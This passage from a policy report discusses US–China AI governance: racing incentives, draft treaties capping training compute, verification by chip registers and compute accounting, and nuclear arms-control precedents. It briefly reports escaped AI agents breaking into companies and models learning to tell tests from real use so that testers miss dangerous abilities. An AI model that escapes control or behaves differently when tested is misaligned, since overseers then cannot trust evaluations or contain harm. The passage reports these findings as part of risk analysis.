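Mutual racing is still stable, because a country that restrains alone gets only 1. The outcome therefore depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, the average payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that was 60% sure its rival would restrain would expect 2.2 from restraint and 2.3 from racing, so it would race. At 80%, it would expect 2.6 from restraint and 2.4 from racing,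 so it would hold back.

Both governments also have to recognise the danger. If only China does, the United States still gets a payoff of 4 by racing alone, so it races whatever China does. China can predict this and will race too.

The dialogue could help with both problems. If Chinese and American testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their models, both governments might conclude that racing alone was worth less than they had thought. A working incident channel could build some trust. Each government would still need verification to know whether the other was secretly training a larger model.

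Public statements suggest that the US government still sees the situation as closer to the original table. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, restraint would weaken the country's defences, even if racing also carried risks.

The table also treats the two countries as equals, although the United States is ahead. A limit that stopped both where they are now would preserve that lead, so China would have reason to refuse it unless it got something in return, such as access to better chips. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in a negotiation, but this would strengthen a rival whose compliance it might doubt.

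### Why fraud is an easier subject

In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud, which he said had "yielded positive results". The two governments can work together on this even though China has not joined the Budapest Convention and relations are otherwise strained.

Suppose a gang in one country uses cloned voices to persuade pensioners in the other to send money. If both governments outlawed this and shared evidence, both countries would have fewer victims. A government that stopped cooperating would save some police time but gain no military advantage, and it could lose the other's help with its own cases. Even without that help, it would still want to arrest fraudsters who robbed its own citizens.

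Some governments do have a reason not to cooperate against cybercrime. A state may tolerate criminals who rob only foreigners, particularly if they are useful to its intelligence services. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) describes government-granted safe havens for cybercriminals as pervasive. But sheltering a fraud gang benefits a government far less than a lead in AI might, so the other side's help with investigations can be enough to persuade it to cooperate.

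### Cybercrime treaties and states' own operations

Governments have already faced this difference in negotiations over computers. The Budapest Convention covers crime and does not restrict states' own cyber operations. Russia has proposed a separate treaty on "information security" at the United Nations since 1998. China has supported some versions, but most UN members have opposed it.

Pavlova and colleagues write that opponents argued that computer technologies have both peaceful and military uses, and so are hard to classify and restrict as weapons. Opponents also thought that the technology was changing too fast for a treaty, that the proposal threatened human rights, and that Russia and China would not comply. Governments had decades of experience with laws against cybercrime, but much less with rules for states' own conduct.

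Most of these objections would also apply to an agreement restraining AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair a hospital's network or help an army shut it down, and an inspector couldn't tell from the model or the computer it runs on which use its owner intends. Pavlova and colleagues think Russia probably wanted to ban some cyber weapons so that it could catch up while the United States and its allies obeyed the rules. American opponents of AI limits could suspect China of the same motive.

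Painter was formerly the US State Department's chief cyber diplomat, and the article openly urges democracies to oppose Russia's plans. But it extends the blame beyond Russia and China, arguing that major powers with offensive capabilities have little interest in limiting what they can do, whatever they say in public. Objections about speed and dual use may be both sound and convenient for a government that does not want limits.

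States that disagreed about the information security treaty still agreed on the UN cybercrime convention. This is good evidence that rivals could agree on common offences for the criminal use of AI, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept limits on what their own armies, intelligence services or leading developers do.

### When rivals have agreed before

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limits on themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. The following year they set up a hotline between their capitals and, with the United Kingdom, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both had reason to fear escalation and radioactive fallout. They kept testing underground and remained enemies, at least as hostile to each other as China and the United States are today.

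A closer precedent is the September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage, which made it easier for both sides to accept. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun more than a year before the agreement, so other causes must explain part of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

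After treaty talks stalled, the United States and Russia proposed non-binding norms for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. UN expert groups that included both countries and China agreed on norms in 2013 and 2015. But according to Pavlova and colleagues, in a later UN working group China had a paragraph removed that made states responsible for proxies operating from their territory. Governments found it easier to endorse general principles than a rule that might be used against them.

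The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, followed the headline *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) with "Don't count them out either," and these examples support the second half. According to the article's summary, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. That fear may have to grow before it changes policy. The nuclear agreements of 1963 followed a crisis that had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and no AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi in the same way.

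For now, the shared interests are narrower. Both governments would suffer if runaway AI agents or criminal groups attacked their banks and hospitals, which often run the same software. Neither wants an accident to look like an act of war, or a machine to start a major military operation without orders from the country's leaders. One country's progress on these problems does not make the other less safe. This helps explain why the two sides have agreed on an incident channel and might agree on human control of military decisions, but have said nothing about the pace of development.

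In his Caixin article, Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires companies to assess many public chatbots before launch, though largely for political content, and the United States has no comparable federal law. A common set of safety tests would be a small burden on either side if it took a few days and most models passed. The difficulty would come when an American model failed while a Chinese competitor was a month behind, and the US government had to decide whether to keep the American model off the market.

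## Proposed limits on frontier training: catastrophic risk and verification

Trump and Xi left the pace of AI development out of their 2026 agreements, but researchers have drafted treaties that would slow it by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Each government would have to give up training runs that might benefit it, and a single breach could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The Council of Europe's older treaties on data protection and cybercrime did not have to work under either condition.

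### What the drafts would limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a complete treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders think that building AI far smarter than people with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

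Nobody can say in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits training compute:

- Parties ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of older models above 10^23.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

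The proposed ban would apply to training runs that use at least a tenth of the computation set by the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or about one five-hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4. Companies could keep running their existing models, and developers of medical systems or self-driving cars could get exemptions.

A cap on computation alone would not stop progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

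The treaty is meant for every state, but the United States and China would control it. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and the council could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. Governments that resent the Budapest Convention because they did not help write it would find much more to object to in this treaty. But parties would need special permission to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, which gives even self-interested governments a reason to join.

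According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties would not have to enforce the ban against non-parties, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. As a last resort, those measures include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Hoffman's team found that enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results in other treaties, but they studied measures such as financial sanctions. The draft justifies force by the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would deny that training a model is one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law.

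### How long the limits would last

The MIRI draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Their conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of researchers solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a short workshop paper, asks how such a limit should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to a cap on training compute while some less advanced countries stay out. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them within that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

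Good conditions for lifting the limits are hard to find. Governments could count accidents fairly easily, but five years without accidents under the limits would reveal little about the danger of more powerful models. A panel of experts could judge that danger better, though a government might not accept its verdict. Finke found no example to copy in the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed, because none of them specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved.

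A fixed term is easy to check and would probably be easier to sign than an open-ended halt. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the five years preparing for that.

### The evidence for catastrophic risk

Governments would accept limits like these only if they thought a catastrophe was a real possibility. The best official summary of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, from February 2026, found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The report concluded that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant skills such as working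 for long periods without supervision.

The break-ins by OpenAI's escaped agents five months later were far from a catastrophe, but they happened to real companies outside the laboratory.

None of this evidence gives a probability. The Safety Report found wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. It also could not determine how much the difficulty of getting materials and laboratory skills still protects people from biological weapons.

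Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, or 51% when the question was worded differently. Because the answers changed this much with the wording, they are better read as opinions than as measurements of the risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in the 2025 RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the view that AI's risks are on a par with nuclear war "debated", although they think it could become a consensus.

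Even a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe from each developer adds up quickly, so a government can want a limit without accepting the highest estimates.

### Why one outsider matters so much

Suppose five frontier developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Now suppose a treaty cuts the risk from four of them to 0.1% each, but the fifth does not join.

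| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4.9% | 39% |
| Four comply, outsider unchanged | 1.4% | 13% |
| Four comply, outsider speeds up and doubles its risk | 2.4% | 21% |
| All five comply | 0.5% | 5% |

Partial coverage clearly helps, since the outsider would have to become about four and a half times as dangerous before the treaty did more harm than good. But the outsider accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, or more than 80% if it speeds up, so stricter rules for the four inside the treaty would reduce that risk very little.

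The arithmetic is much the same for an ordinary harm. If five companies each leak 1,000 customer records a year and a privacy law cuts four of them to 100, the total falls from 5,000 to 1,400, and the fifth company is again responsible for most of what remains. But a data-protection authority can fine that company, make it warn its customers and expect fewer leaks the next year. If the fifth AI developer causes mass deaths, prosecuting it afterwards cannot repair the loss, and if people have permanently lost control of AI, there may be nobody left who could prosecute.

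The figures are invented, and real risks would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and could make the same mistake. A developer outside the treaty might also be less dangerous if it were well behind the leaders. The example still shows why a treaty against catastrophe needs to cover nearly every capable developer, and why its parties would want to discover a breach before the training run finishes.

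### Checking a limit step by step

Verification would start with declarations. Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days to register the location, chip types and serial numbers of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and it updates the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that much computing power. A cluster below the limit would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

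Inspectors then have to check whether the register is complete. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s from their size and electricity use. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be very hard to find.

This is why the draft also requires tracking the chips themselves, starting at the factory. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine the process depends on. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and a broken chip would stay on the register until officials had watched it being destroyed. China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access there too.

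At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. If a party suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. A serious gap in the draft is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

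Counting chips does not show how they are used. A company could use the same chips to answer customers' questions, which the treaty allows, or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors can address this with compute accounting, in which the operator declares every job and the inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to the chips' total working time.

For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the speed the draft assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 96% of the month's chip-hours. They could pick declared jobs at random, rerun parts of them and compare the results, and use power meters to check whether the chips had done more work than the operator declared.

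The last checks rely on people. Intelligence agencies would keep watching, and officials could interview researchers about their work. The draft also protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

Interviews and whistleblowers matter most for verifying the ban on research, because people can develop a new idea without a data centre until they need to test it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such tests require computation and that only a small number of people can advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.

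### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. Three depend on people and could start with little preparation. The other three depend on chips or devices attached to the chips, and a determined state could probably get around these until researchers make much more progress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most verification methods need years of research, but that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

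| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Possible now, given access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work (Baker and colleagues) |
| Cloud companies' billing records and site power meters | Usable now for rough checks (Ansari) |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
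| A meter built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of research, then 4 years to spread widely (Ansari) |

The built-in meter would take five and a half to eight years, so Finke's five-year agreement would end before the meter was in wide use. Any treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 also begin only when someone funds the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips, and in April 2026 Ansari found no working prototype of a meter.

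Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but on computers whose owners were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are trying to hide their training, so the laboratory results may make it look readier than it is.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

Inspectors could easily learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as a company's training methods, its customers' data or a military's plans. A government that feared this would refuse to let them in.

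The main technical way to protect secrets during verification is to have a computer process them instead of showing them to a person. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, proposes simple checking devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust. Computers in the separate centre could rerun a declared job and report only whether it matched the declaration.

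The MIRI draft adds rules for inspectors, who could not take storage devices or data away from a training site. The system would log their access to sensitive files. Members of a challenge inspection team would need the inspected country's approval, and that country could send an observer when foreign officials interviewed its researchers. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

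However, the draft also requires its technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A French developer would have to let both governments see a list of its chips and their locations. This may be necessary for the two rivals to trust the results, but it would make the treaty harder for anyone else to join.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power or hold back innovation. They would monitor only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They suggest that several parties should have to approve the use of any device that can shut down chips as well as observe them.

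### Supervision and exit under the older treaties

The Council of Europe's cybercrime and data-protection treaties have no inspectors. The Budapest Convention's committee chooses a few articles at a time, sends the parties questionnaires about them, and publishes an assessment that the parties discuss and adopt together. The original Convention 108 lets its committee give opinions and propose improvements, but not examine a particular country. Convention 108+ would add regular evaluations.

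This kind of supervision can work even though it is slow. In 2014 the cybercrime committee found that states typically took six to 24 months to answer requests for mutual legal assistance, and that police abandoned many investigations as a result. Those cases were failures, but others succeeded, and the parties learned from the delays and later wrote a protocol to speed up cooperation. They could do this because the delays had not destroyed anything they needed to correct the problem.

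Late detection would do much more harm under a training limit. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about two months. A questionnaire sent every two years would probably arrive after the developer had finished the model. The authorities could then order the developer to delete it, but by then somebody might have copied it, or it might already have done the damage the limit was meant to prevent.

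The older treaties are also easy to leave. A party can withdraw from Convention 108 with six months' notice and from the Budapest Convention with three, without giving a reason. A state that leaves mostly harms itself, because it loses freer data flows or quick access to evidence.

A state that withdraws from an agreement limiting AI training would keep its chips and researchers. The MIRI draft therefore requires the state to give 12 months' notice and declare that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula from nuclear treaties. Before withdrawing, the state must hand over its large chip clusters or disable them, and the other parties may still use force if it later tries to build superintelligence.

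Finke would require only four months' notice, because the fastest builders of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up and began to build a data centre, a party that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider overtook it. But the same short notice would give the remaining parties little time to respond if one of their own members wanted to race.

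Neither clause would restrain a determined government for long. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice (Finke incorrectly says six), and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They found no clear precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment, and a state leaving to use its chips would have a strong reason to refuse.

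### The US–China verification paper

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by twelve researchers from China and the West. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* describes how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. For example, a country could replace "We develop AI responsibly" with "no training run at this site exceeded 10^25 FLOP in March".

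The paper groups methods for checking claims into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. It also discusses how the two countries could develop these methods together. Joint development matters because neither government is likely to trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone.

The researchers do not speak for their governments. They write that some of the methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. The paper is good evidence that specialists in the two countries can agree on what needs checking, but it gives little indication of whether Washington or Beijing would let the other's inspectors into a data centre.

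### Nuclear arms control as the alternative model

Proposals for limiting AI most often use nuclear arms control as their precedent. Like a training limit, it involved rivals, military advantage and catastrophic risk, so it is a much closer match than data protection. It also shows that hostile states will accept intrusive checks. Under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites hundreds of times within a few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with cameras, sensors and seals.

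In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors overcame. For that to happen, governments would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

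*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many give reasons to doubt that governments could simply create an IAEA for AI. Uranium is radioactive and has few uses, whereas chips give off no radiation and run much of the economy. Trained models, unlike bombs, can be copied. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. No event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger of AI.

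The politics of early nuclear control are discouraging too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object to a freeze on AI training for the same reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when the superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

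That treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise have been. But India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining, Israel is widely believed to have done so, and North Korea left. The world has survived these failures so far because the threat of retaliation discourages countries from using the weapons they have. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could end humanity. If they are right, a training limit would have to work better than the most successful nuclear treaty has.

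The history of biological weapons is a stronger warning about weak verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them completely but had no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. An AI treaty that relied on promises could fail in the same way, and much sooner.

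### If intrusive checks are unobtainable

The obvious objection to these drafts is that neither the United States nor China would let the other inspect its most valuable data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that disputes over access, security and relative advantage could derail even talks about AI safety.

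Better inspections would not remove all of these obstacles. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure an agreement that binds both sides. Such threats might persuade China to negotiate, but they would also give Chinese officials even more reason to see inspections as a way to keep their country behind.

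Supporters of verification can reply that a less ambitious agreement needs less access. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly argues that developers can work under limits that independent auditors can check. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. A limit on capability would be harder to check than a limit on computation.

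Arms control also began with what the parties could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Scher and colleagues describe a similar path for AI, starting with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks, and adding inspections later.

A higher cap would also make the inspectors' work easier. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 39% of a month's chip-hours, compared with 4% for a run one-tenth the size. Inspectors could leave far more chip-hours unexplained and still be confident that no such run had taken place that month. But the higher cap would also allow training runs ten times as large.

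War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, discusses an agreement between these extremes. The United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and ban any large run that was not declared and monitored. Both might want this if they expected development to continue anyway and feared a sudden surprise. But if either thought a short lead could bring lasting dominance, it would have a strong reason to hide its largest run.

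A modest agreement might still do as much good as a strict one if everyone joined it. Suppose all five developers accepted light rules that halved the risk from each, to 0.5% a year. The total risk would be 2.5% a year, almost the same as under the strict treaty if the one developer outside it speeds up. This comparison assumes that light rules could halve the risk. A duty to declare a dangerous training run does not make the run safer unless another government can respond before it ends.
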